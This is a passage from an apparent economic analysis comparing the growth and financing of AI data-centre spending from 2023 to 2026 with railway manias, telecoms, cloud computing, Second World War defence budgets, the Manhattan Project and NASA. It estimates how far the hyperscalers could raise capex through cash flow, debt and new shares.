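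The total overstates spending on cloud computing because it includes Amazon's warehouses, office buildings and the computers behind Google's and Facebook's own services. The companies paid for nearly all of it from their earnings, so they could keep building without persuading new investors each year. But unless they borrowed, the growth in their profits limited how fast they could build.

No crash followed. Capex stalled in 2023, and spending on AI then took over.

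### The booms compared

The table gives spending in the prices of the time. The row for American railroads uses miles of new track instead, because no good yearly spending figures are available.

| Boom | Years from take-off to peak | Total increase | Average yearly growth | Largest increase in two years | Share of GDP, start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1835–39 | 4 | 6.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.3% to 2% |
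| British railways, 1844–47 | 3 | 8.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 6-fold | 1% to 7.3% |
| US railroads, from 1865 | 6–7 | about 7-fold | about 1.35-fold | – | Peak of perhaps 6% |
| US telecoms, 1996–2000 | 4 | at most 2.7-fold | at most 1.28-fold | about 1.6-fold, if growth was steady | Peak of 1.2–1.5% |
| Cloud computing, 2010–22 | 12 | 21-fold | 1.29-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| AI, 2023–26 (four hyperscalers) | 3 so far | 4.7-fold | 1.67-fold | 2.9-fold | 0.6% to 2.3% so far |

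AI spending is growing by nearly 70 percent a year, faster than in any of the other booms except the British railway mania of the 1840s. The rate depends on the starting year. Wachter and Wachter's figures for five companies rise to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. That is growth of 49 percent a year from 2022, but 71 percent a year from 2023, when spending had stalled. Wachter and Wachter expect about $1.09 trillion in 2027, a rise of 44 percent. Their totals leave out xAI and four specialist cloud companies, which would have added only about $38 billion, or 10 percent, in 2025.

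The booms also differ in where the money came from and how they ended.

| Boom | Main source of money | Time from commitment to use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Individual shareholders, in instalments | 2–5 years | Financial crisis, unpaid calls and poor returns |
| US railroads | Bonds and shares, with government help | Several years | Panic of 1873 |
| US telecoms | Mostly debt | 1–3 years to build, but much fibre stayed unused for longer | Overestimated demand and bankruptcies |
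| Cloud computing | Company earnings | 1–2 years | No crash; AI spending took over |
| AI | Company earnings and a growing amount of debt | Usually 1–4 years | Still under way |

British railway spending grew sixfold between 1844 and 1846, from a base of 1 percent of GDP. If AI investment grew sixfold from its present level, it would reach almost 14 percent of US GDP, about twice the railways' peak. Other private technologies have probably grown tenfold within two years when they were still tiny, but AI passed that stage long ago.

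Promised investment can grow more than tenfold in two years. British railway promoters obtained permission to raise £18 million in 1844, and two years later they were asking for £304 million, 17 times as much. These plans were a poor guide to how much railway would be built. The closest modern equivalent to uncalled railway capital, which investors had pledged but not yet been asked to pay, is a data centre lease that has been signed but hasn't started. Microsoft's obligations under such leases more than doubled in nine months, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some of the leases will not start until its 2031 financial year.

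If AI investment matched the railway mania's peak of 7.3 percent of GDP, it would total about $2.3 trillion a year, or 3.2 times the hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026. That multiple may be too low, because railway companies spent in Britain while the hyperscalers build worldwide. Epoch AI assumes that roughly 70 percent of hyperscaler investment takes place in the United States. On that assumption, AI investment in the United States is 1.6 percent of GDP and could grow 4.6-fold before it matched the railways' peak share.

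Comparing AI with total investment gives a similar answer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI will account for about 14 percent of US private fixed investment in 2026, while railways took half of all British investment in 1847. Half of US private fixed investment would be about $2.75 trillion, nearly four times the hyperscalers' capex. At its recent growth rate, AI investment would reach 7.3 percent of GDP in a little over two years.

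The mania's peak is not a hard limit, since Britain in the 1840s was poor by modern standards and most of its people had little to invest. Odlyzko therefore also compares railway spending with taxes, using them as a rough guide to how much income people had to spare. Railway spending in 1847 was about 73 percent of government revenue. The same proportion of American taxes in 2009 would have been $3.7 trillion, which is five times what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, so even this more generous comparison leaves room for less than a tenfold increase.

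### Why the life of the assets matters

British companies could stop building in 1850 and still have a railway network. AI companies would soon lose much of what they had built, because chips become outdated within years while railway lines and optical fibre can last for decades. If assets lose their value evenly over their useful lives, the yearly cost of keeping a stock of them at the same value is

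yearly replacement = value of the stock ÷ useful life

The table applies this to assets that last five years, roughly like AI servers, and 30 years, roughly like railway lines.

| Value of the stock | Replacement each year, 5-year assets | Replacement each year, 30-year assets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $33 billion |
| $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $333 billion |

Replacing a $10 trillion stock of five-year assets would take more than 6 percent of US GDP every year. That is close to the share of GDP that railway spending reached at the peak of the railway mania, and that peak lasted only a year. Replacing the same stock of 30-year assets would take about 1 percent a year.

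By the end of 1850, investors had put £246 million into British railways. Over the next ten years, companies spent an average of £10 million a year, and the network still grew by more than half. If everything built by the end of 1850 had worn out in five years, replacing it would have cost about £49 million a year, more than companies spent at the height of the mania.

Short asset lives matter less while the stock is expanding. Doubling a $1 trillion stock in one year takes $1 trillion of new equipment plus that year's replacements, for a total of $1.2 trillion with five-year assets and $1.03 trillion with 30-year assets. A brief surge is therefore almost as affordable with chips as with railways, but keeping the stock at its new size afterwards costs much more with chips.

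Short-lived assets also make it riskier to build before customers arrive. A carrier that laid too much fibre in 2000 could still sell it years later. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, so chips left idle for three years would lose 58 percent. AI investors therefore have a stronger reason to build in stages than railway or telecom investors had.

The gap is smaller when the stock is measured in computing power instead of dollars. If a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing each year as the year before, it buys about 5.2 times as much after five years. A company could then replace equipment that cost $200 billion with equally powerful equipment for about $39 billion, close to the $33 billion a year needed for 30-year assets. Few developers can settle for that, however, because a company whose computing power stayed the same for five years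 would fall far behind any competitor that kept spending $200 billion a year.

Some parts of a data centre wear out slowly. If two-thirds of a $1 trillion stock is equipment that lasts five years and the rest is buildings and power systems that last 30, replacement would cost about $144 billion a year. That is less than the $200 billion a year for a stock made up entirely of chips, but more than four times the annual cost of replacing one made up entirely of 30-year assets.

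## How much private firms can pay for and borrow

For years, the largest AI companies could pay for nearly everything they built from their own earnings, unlike the railway and telecom companies, but they are quickly taking on more debt. In the 2024 financial year, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) took on new debt equal to 9 percent of their capex. By mid-2026 the share had reached 32 percent, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026).

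How much these companies can spend therefore depends more and more on what lenders and investors will provide. Companies usually spend their own cash first, then borrow, then sell shares or find a partner to own the buildings. Meta plans to do all of these, according to Mint's *Meta Platform seeks to raise $95 billion through stock offering*.

### Cash from the business

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before the company invests any of it. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which pays for dividends and share buybacks. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or raise money from outside.

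In June 2026, Epoch AI used the five hyperscalers' filings to estimate when their combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at an earlier date moves the crossing by a quarter either way, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. The estimate counts only cash payments for equipment, so it leaves out new finance leases, which take little cash at the start but commit a company to later payments.

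Capex overtook operating cash flow in the third quarter, as projected. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter. The four companies other than Oracle had $62 billion left after capex over the previous 12 months, down from $151 billion in the 12-month period ending a quarter earlier. Their combined free cash flow in the third quarter was therefore $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. It had averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so it was almost certainly negative this time.

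| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative free cash flow in the third quarter |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, −$9.1 billion in the third |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |
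| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Alphabet crossed early by three quarters and Meta by a year. Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that Alphabet's second quarter was its first with negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company. A European Commission fine and the cost of stocking chips to sell to customers made its third quarter worse. One negative quarter doesn't prove a lasting change, especially at Amazon, which collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

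Forecasters disagree about how large the shortfall will become. In July, The Next Web reported Reuters figures in which the five companies' annual capex rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion. The $194 billion difference would use up nearly all of their 2025 free cash flow and leave them close to break-even. By late November, Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expected free cash flow to be about −$200 billion in 2027 and positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. If Epoch AI's two trends continued for a year after the crossing, the shortfall would reach about $330 billion a year.

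AI could also weaken the older businesses that pay for it. Alphabet's advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below analysts' forecasts in the third quarter. Cai and Sriram report that an executive blamed the slowdown in search advertising on greater use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google's search engine. The company is still experimenting with ads in AI Mode.

The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that all the hyperscalers except Oracle hold large cash reserves. A company can spend its reserves only once, though, and Meta's $82 billion would cover about seven months of its 2026 capex. The company also has almost as much long-term debt. Ending buybacks would provide limited help because companies normally pay for them out of free cash flow. Once that is negative, ending buybacks reduces what a company must borrow but produces no new cash.

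### Bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest for a fixed period and then repays the amount borrowed. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have sold bonds in 2026, but Microsoft has not.

| Company | Dollar bonds in 2026 | Bonds in other currencies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | – |
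| Oracle | $25 billion | – |

These figures, from Brill, total about $229 billion. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* cites a Reuters analysis that puts hyperscaler borrowing at $279 billion by early December, more than two and a half times the 2025 total, and all AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. A market newsletter quoted in Asianet Newsable's *The $182B AI Financing Hangover* (2026) counts $182 billion of bonds from large technology companies by mid-November, up from $17 billion in 2024. The counts cover different companies and kinds of debt, but all show a steep rise.

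Credit ratings limit this borrowing. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's compare a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). FactSet puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion, and each company except Oracle owes around one year's EBITDA or less. The agencies would typically consider downgrading any of the four stronger companies if its debt minus cash passed 1 to 1.5 times EBITDA.

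Oracle is much closer to the limit of what it can borrow. In July, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of its rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Many pension funds and insurers may buy only investment-grade bonds, so another cut would shut Oracle out of much of the bond market.

Lenders also limit how much they hold from one company or industry, however safe it seems. Technology is now the largest sector in the American investment-grade market. FactSet reports that investors ordered 3.2 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in March, but only 2.5 times as many in a later $25 billion sale. From 2012 to 2025, technology companies paid less to borrow than the average investment-grade company, but they now pay 0.15 percentage points more.

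Lenders have become much choosier since October. They measure risk by the spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government. The Reuters analysis published by CNA found that spreads rose much more for some borrowers than for others over the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Median increase in spread |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
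| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | 557 basis points |

An increase of 15 basis points on $100 billion of bonds costs $150 million a year, which is a very small sum for Amazon. Interest rates therefore do little to limit borrowing by the strongest companies, which depends more on how much of their debt lenders are willing to hold. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, by contrast, now yield around 17.5 percent, and the company plans to avoid selling more at such rates through 2027.

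General interest rates add to every borrower's costs. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.92 percent on November 24, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate in December, according to the German article *Tech-Anleihen* (2026). The article also reports that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60 percent more than in 2026.

### New shares

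A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing owners are left with a smaller part of the business. Their loss of ownership, called dilution, is

dilution = money raised ÷ (value of the company before the sale + money raised)

A company worth $3 trillion that sells $300 billion of new shares dilutes its existing shareholders by about 9 percent. They still gain if the investment adds more to the company's value than it costs.

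Large technology companies had spent years buying back shares rather than selling them. In June 2026 Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale and raised it to $84.75 billion a day later. Only $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is a programme of gradual sales, mainly to cover taxes on shares that Alphabet gives its employees. This saves cash that would otherwise have gone to those taxes.

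In October Meta announced an even larger plan, worth $97.5 billion. It consists of $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each, $12.5 billion of preferred stock and up to $60 billion of later sales at market prices (Business Standard, *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). The later sales will start only after a new class of non-voting shares begins trading, probably in early 2027. Meta had created that class a week before the announcement (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). The non-voting shares let the company raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026).

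Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to AI companies, have together offered to buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. When suppliers finance their customers, part of the money returns to them as sales. Such financing adds less to the industry's spending power than outside money would, and if demand falls, the supplier could lose both sales and money on its investment.

Share sales would probably respond more to a decisive AI result than any other source of money. Lenders receive the same interest whether AI is a modest success or transforms the economy, so good news makes them feel safer without making them much richer, while shareholders keep the gains. Good news would also push up share prices, so a company could raise more money for the same dilution.

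### Leases, special-purpose vehicles and private credit

A company can also rent a data centre that someone else builds. The owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. It borrows against the expected rent, and its debt doesn't appear on the tenant's balance sheet.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known example of a company keeping most of a data center project's debt off its own books. In October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the project, which was expected to cost $27 billion. Meta will start renting the campus in 2029. Its first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, so Meta records a smaller obligation than it would for a long loan. But Meta also guaranteed lenders a minimum value for the campus during its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the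 campus is worth less than that minimum, Meta must pay part of the difference. It therefore still bears much of the risk.

FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. Leases let a company build more now, but it has to pay for them out of future cash flow. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for the 2027 financial year. Meta has about $825 billion of future spending commitments of all kinds, equal to almost six years of capex at its 2026 rate.

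Much of the money for leased data centres comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly rather than through banks or public bond sales. Some funds also finance the chips. In October SpaceX announced that an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm, would buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments of about $40 billion.

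The risk of such loans depends heavily on the tenant and on the building being finished. Over three months, spreads rose by 61 basis points on the bonds of a data-centre owner that rents to Amazon, but by 290 on those for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave rents. The Helios bonds paid 9.875 percent when Galaxy sold them in July. By November 5 their price had fallen enough for a new buyer to earn 13 percent, according to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*. S&P lowered the rating of another project, in Chicago, after delays to its power lines pushed its opening into 2028.

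Collateral still makes borrowing much cheaper. CoreWeave expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, less than half the yield on its unsecured bonds, because the lender can seize Nvidia chips if CoreWeave doesn't pay. The loan should cover more than 90 percent of the cost of the equipment involved. Brill says lenders increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings rather than construction sites, and stronger leases. Those terms suit ordinary growth better than a sudden surge, when most new projects would still be under construction.

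### Investors in AI developers

Developers without a large older business depend more on outside investors. Two of them recently tested how much those investors would pay, with very different results.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a separate sale. Anthropic had also raised $65 billion in May, so it took in about $183 billion within six months. The two November sales diluted its owners by only about 8 percent, because investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

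Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Those orders were worth about $400 billion at the marketed price. Investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction, so true demand was probably lower. SpaceX had set the previous record for a stock-market debut in June, when it raised $75 billion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

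Anthropic's revenue has grown enough to explain the enthusiasm, from $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 to $17 billion in the third quarter alone. According to the prospectus, as reported in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month before. But quarterly growth had slowed to 47 percent, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

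OpenAI has had more trouble, although most of the information comes from unnamed sources. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it cut the target to $20 billion in October as some investors reduced their commitments, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By mid-November it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC sources cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) cites six people who told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was still looking for the rest at the start of December.

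The companies' losses help to explain the difference. A person familiar with the figures told Bloomberg that OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). An unnamed source put its operating loss at $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including pay in shares (*OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, PYMNTS, 2026). OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. It has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027 and plans to borrow even though no major agency has rated its debt.

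If Anthropic spent all $118 billion of its November money on a single computing system, using it for one training run would cost about $12 billion under the one-tenth rule, 12 times as much as a $1 billion run. But Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, about 11 times its annualised revenue in October. The company warns in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on borrowed money too, and that they might delay, reprice or fail to deliver capacity if credit becomes scarce.

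### A ceiling for the five largest companies

The five hyperscalers generate roughly $700 billion of operating cash flow a year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spent about $640 billion on capex in the 12 months to September and had $62 billion left. That calculation leaves out Oracle's cash flow and includes some equipment on finance leases, two errors that partly cancel out.

Suppose lenders would let the companies' total debt rise to a multiple *m* of yearly operating cash flow. The most that they could spend in one year is then

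ceiling = operating cash flow + (*m* × operating cash flow − existing debt)

Existing debt is also about $700 billion. The table compares the result with FactSet's estimate of close to $800 billion for the five companies' capex in 2026, and the new borrowing with all investment-grade bonds that American companies sell in a year. American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds of every grade from January to August 2026, and at that pace investment-grade sales should reach about $2.4 trillion for the year.

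| Debt limit, as a multiple of cash flow | New borrowing | Ceiling for one year | Multiple of 2026 capex | New borrowing as a share of investment-grade sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1.8 | 29% |
| 3 | $1.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 2.6 | 58% |
| 4 | $2.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 3.5 | 88% |

The borrowing in the first row would be difficult but possible. The companies would sell two and a half times as many bonds as they have this year, and some would probably lose their high credit ratings. The borrowing in the third row is hard to believe, because lenders would have to lend five companies almost as much as they now lend to all investment-grade borrowers. A limit of about three times cash flow, or $2.1 trillion, seems a generous upper estimate for a year in which investors were convinced. That is about 7 percent of world fixed investment, which is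 roughly $30 trillion a year.

Selling shares would raise the ceiling. The sales that Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic announced in 2026 total about $377 billion, though Alphabet and Meta will make $100 billion of theirs gradually. If convinced investors bought $400 billion of new shares from the five hyperscalers in a year, the ceiling would reach $2.5 trillion, about three times current capex. Investors might buy much more after a decisive result, but $1 trillion would still raise the ceiling only to $3.1 trillion. Tenfold growth, to $8 trillion, would require nearly $6 trillion from shareholders in one year, or a government willing to guarantee the debt.

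Two checks suggest that lenders would normally stop well short of $2.1 trillion. If all five companies spent 174 percent of their operating cash flow on capex, as Oracle did, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lenders already charge Oracle considerably more than the others. If the companies sell $420 billion of bonds, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, and their cash flow grows 23 percent, they will have about $1.3 trillion to spend in 2027.

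### What AI would have to earn

The companies could manage the interest on $1.4 trillion of new debt, which at 6 percent would be $84 billion a year, or 12 percent of their operating cash flow. The greater burden is that most of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete before the bonds come due.

The revenue needed to cover both costs is

yearly revenue = investment × (yearly loss of value + cost of finance) ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

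FactSet estimates that processors and servers make up about 60 percent of capex. If they last five years and everything else lasts 30, a $2.1 trillion investment loses about $280 billion of its value each year. Paying lenders and shareholders a 6 percent return on the whole sum would take another $126 billion a year. If half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, AI would have to bring in about $810 billion a year to cover both. At the ceilings of $1.4 trillion and $2.8 trillion, it would have to bring in about $540 billion and $1.1 trillion a year.

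OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, although they calculate revenue differently. They would need 7.5 times as much to reach $810 billion. That would take five quarters at their latest growth of almost 50 percent a quarter, or almost three years if they doubled each year. Hyperscalers also earn AI revenue from other customers and from their own products, which makes the target easier to reach. But the $810 billion would pay for only one year's investment, on top of what the companies have already built.

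### Whether revenue would raise the ceiling

Financial professionals increasingly see this borrowing as a danger. In a Federal Reserve survey that closed on October 28, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, more than named any other risk. They worried about high share prices, cyberattacks and complex forms of AI financing. The survey measures opinion, not the likelihood of a crisis. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the build-out is extremely intense and concentrated, but that its financing is not yet as fragile as that of the dot-com boom. Its analysts see the main risk as a shift from cash to debt before the returns justify it, which is now under way.

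More optimistic investors reply that the companies' capacity to borrow is growing along with their debts. Brill calculates that hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. He cites projections that EBITDA will grow 30 percent a year through 2029. Google Cloud had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter. It has $561 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil and expects to record more than 55 percent of that as revenue within two years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

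EBITDA makes a company's finances look stronger than they are because it leaves out depreciation, which is one of the largest costs for a company that has to replace its chips every few years. Signed contracts also produce revenue only if the customers can pay. FactSet warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors or rapid growth to pay their bills. A loss of confidence in these developers would therefore reduce the hyperscalers' expected revenue just when they needed to borrow more.

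Higher revenue does raise the amount companies can spend, as the optimists argue, and borrowing magnifies the effect. If debt is limited to three times yearly cash flow, each extra dollar of cash flow lets the companies spend four dollars more that year, one from the cash itself and three from new loans. But the first year of a surge would use up all their spare borrowing capacity, leaving them owing $2.1 trillion after spending $2.1 trillion. If cash flow then grew 23 percent, they could spend only about $1.3 trillion in the second year. Spending $2.1 trillion again would require cash flow to grow 50 percent, even before they paid interest on the new debt. That is about twice the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, and much of the equipment bought in the first year would not yet be producing revenue.

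## How fast spending rose in wartime and in state megaprojects

Governments at war have increased their spending faster, and for longer, than the largest AI companies could. The United States increased its defence spending 15-fold between 1940 and 1942, then tripled it by 1944. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which are more often compared to AI, were both small compared with today's AI investment.

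### Defence spending in the Second World War

The table uses the official budget series for 1940 to 1945, as reproduced in US Government Spending (2009). Fiscal years then ended in June, so the figure for 1942 includes only about seven months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The first column of shares comes from the historian Tassava, and the second from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

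| Year | US defence spending, fiscal year | Multiple of previous year | Share of GDP, budget figures | Share of national income, calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about $1 billion | – | – | 1% |
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | – | 1.6% | 2% |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 3.9 | 5.1% | 11% |
| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 4.0 | 15.9% | 31% |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 2.6 | 32.2% | 42% |
| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 1.2 | 36.0% | 42% |
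| 1945 | $83.0 billion | 1.05 | 37.2% | – |

The sum for 1939 is an estimate, calculated as Harrison's 1 percent of the $91 billion national product given in the encyclopedia article *Economy, World War II*.

The two columns of shares differ partly because the budget figures run half a year behind the calendar, which matters when spending is quadrupling. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), like Harrison, puts defence at more than 40 percent of GDP in 1943 and 1944. VoxEU, an economics site, puts the 1945 share at just over 37 percent, in line with the budget figures.

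US rearmament began in earnest after Germany defeated France in June 1940. Military spending peaked four to five years later, but it had reached 80 percent of the peak by fiscal 1943. It grew tenfold in the two years to June 1943, starting from 5 percent of GDP. None of the private booms in railways, telecoms or cloud computing grew nearly that fast. The starting level was also more than twice the hyperscalers' current capex as a share of GDP.

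British military spending rose even faster at first. The spending figures in the table are approximate because they are Harrison's military shares multiplied by his estimates of British GDP.

| Year | Military share of British national income | Military spending, 1990 dollars | Combat aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 15% | $43 billion | 1,300 (last four months) |
| 1940 | 44% | $139 billion | 8,600 |
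| 1941 | 53% | $182 billion | 13,200 |
| 1942 | 52% | $184 billion | 17,700 |
| 1943 | 55% | $199 billion | 21,200 |
| 1944 | 53% | $183 billion | 22,700 |

British military spending more than tripled in 1940, although it had already taken 15 percent of national income in 1939. By 1941 the government's share of national income was close to its all-time peak.

### The Manhattan Project

American work on the atomic bomb started with very little money. *Piles of piles* (2020), a history of early reactor research, describes a programme with an estimated cost of $350,000. In November 1941, a scientific report estimated that bombs would take three or four years and cost $80–130 million. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later, within the estimated time, but the work cost far more than the report had estimated.

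President Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb project tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The yearly spending figures usually quoted for the project come from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Year | Manhattan Project spending | Multiple of previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | – | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $344 million | about 21 | 0.2% |
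| 1944 | $939 million | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.5 | 0.1% |

These figures add up to $2.2 billion, the total given in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is 15 times an official estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Officials approved a much smaller project at the start and kept paying as its cost rose, so nobody had to approve $2 billion up front. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to open-ended funding.

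The project's managers, however, built plants for both uranium and plutonium because they were unsure which way of making bomb fuel would work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says they also skipped the pilot plants that engineers normally use to test a process, and then faced repeated shutdowns and constant repairs during trial runs. They were willing to waste money because they thought Germany might get the bomb first. Investors in the example discussed earlier had a similar reason to hurry, since they would have lost most of the prize by delaying.

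Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories rather than research. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the official history to show that plant accounted for about 73 percent of spending to the end of 1945, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, for only 4 percent. Modern AI development also spends heavily on equipment.

### NASA and the disputed shares

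Congress agreed to fund a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. The table uses NASA's spending by fiscal year from the federal budget tables.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Multiple of previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.4 billion | – | 0.1% |
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 1962 | $1.3 billion | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.0 | 0.4% |
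| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| 1965 | $5.1 billion | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 1967 | $5.4 billion | 0.9 | 0.6% |

Published shares of GDP for the two projects vary because writers measure different things. Epoch AI gives 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for all of NASA, each in its peak year. The Congressional Research Service also gives 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, but it gives 0.4 percent for Apollo alone, which received $3.0 billion in 1966. It puts NASA's total funding that year at $4.5 billion, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. The $4.5 billion probably leaves out buildings and administration.

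Higher shares for the Manhattan Project usually come from dividing its entire cost by one year's GDP. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) does this openly, getting 1 percent with 1944 GDP or 2 percent with the much smaller GDP of 1940. Tunguz lists 0.9 percent as a single year's spending, but that would have required about $2 billion that year, nearly the project's entire cost. His 0.7 percent for Apollo is close to the share for all of NASA.

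The Congressional Research Service also dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, which must be a mistake. It puts peak spending at 1 percent of federal outlays, which would have been $0.9 billion in 1944 and less than $0.6 billion in 1946, but only about $0.3 billion of the project's total remained to spend by 1946. A chart from the project's own records, described in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, shows monthly spending peaking around 1944.

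### Why small programmes can grow so fast

The Manhattan Project's 21-fold increase in 1943 looks far more dramatic than anything in the defence budget, but it took only $328 million. The same sum would have raised the defence budget of fiscal 1942 by 1.3 percent. In general,

yearly multiple = 1 + (increase in spending ÷ spending the year before)

so a programme that starts near zero can have almost any multiple. Measured from the early $350,000 programme, the project's budget grew more than 6,000-fold.

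The increase in a programme's share of GDP is a better guide to how much an economy had to change. The table gives both measures, with the four hyperscalers for comparison.

| Programme | Time from decision to peak | Share of GDP, start to peak | Largest one-year multiple | Largest one-year rise, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence, from mid-1940 | 4–5 years | 1.6% to 37–42% | 4.0 | 16–20 |
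| Britain's war economy, from September 1939 | about 4 years, but almost there in 2 | 15% to 55% | 3.2 | 29 |
| Manhattan Project, from January 1942 | about 2 years | 0.01% to 0.4% | about 21 | 0.25 |
| NASA, from 1961 | 4–5 years | 0.1% to 0.8% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| AI, four hyperscalers, 2023–26 | Still rising | 0.6% to 2.3% so far | 1.8 | 1 |

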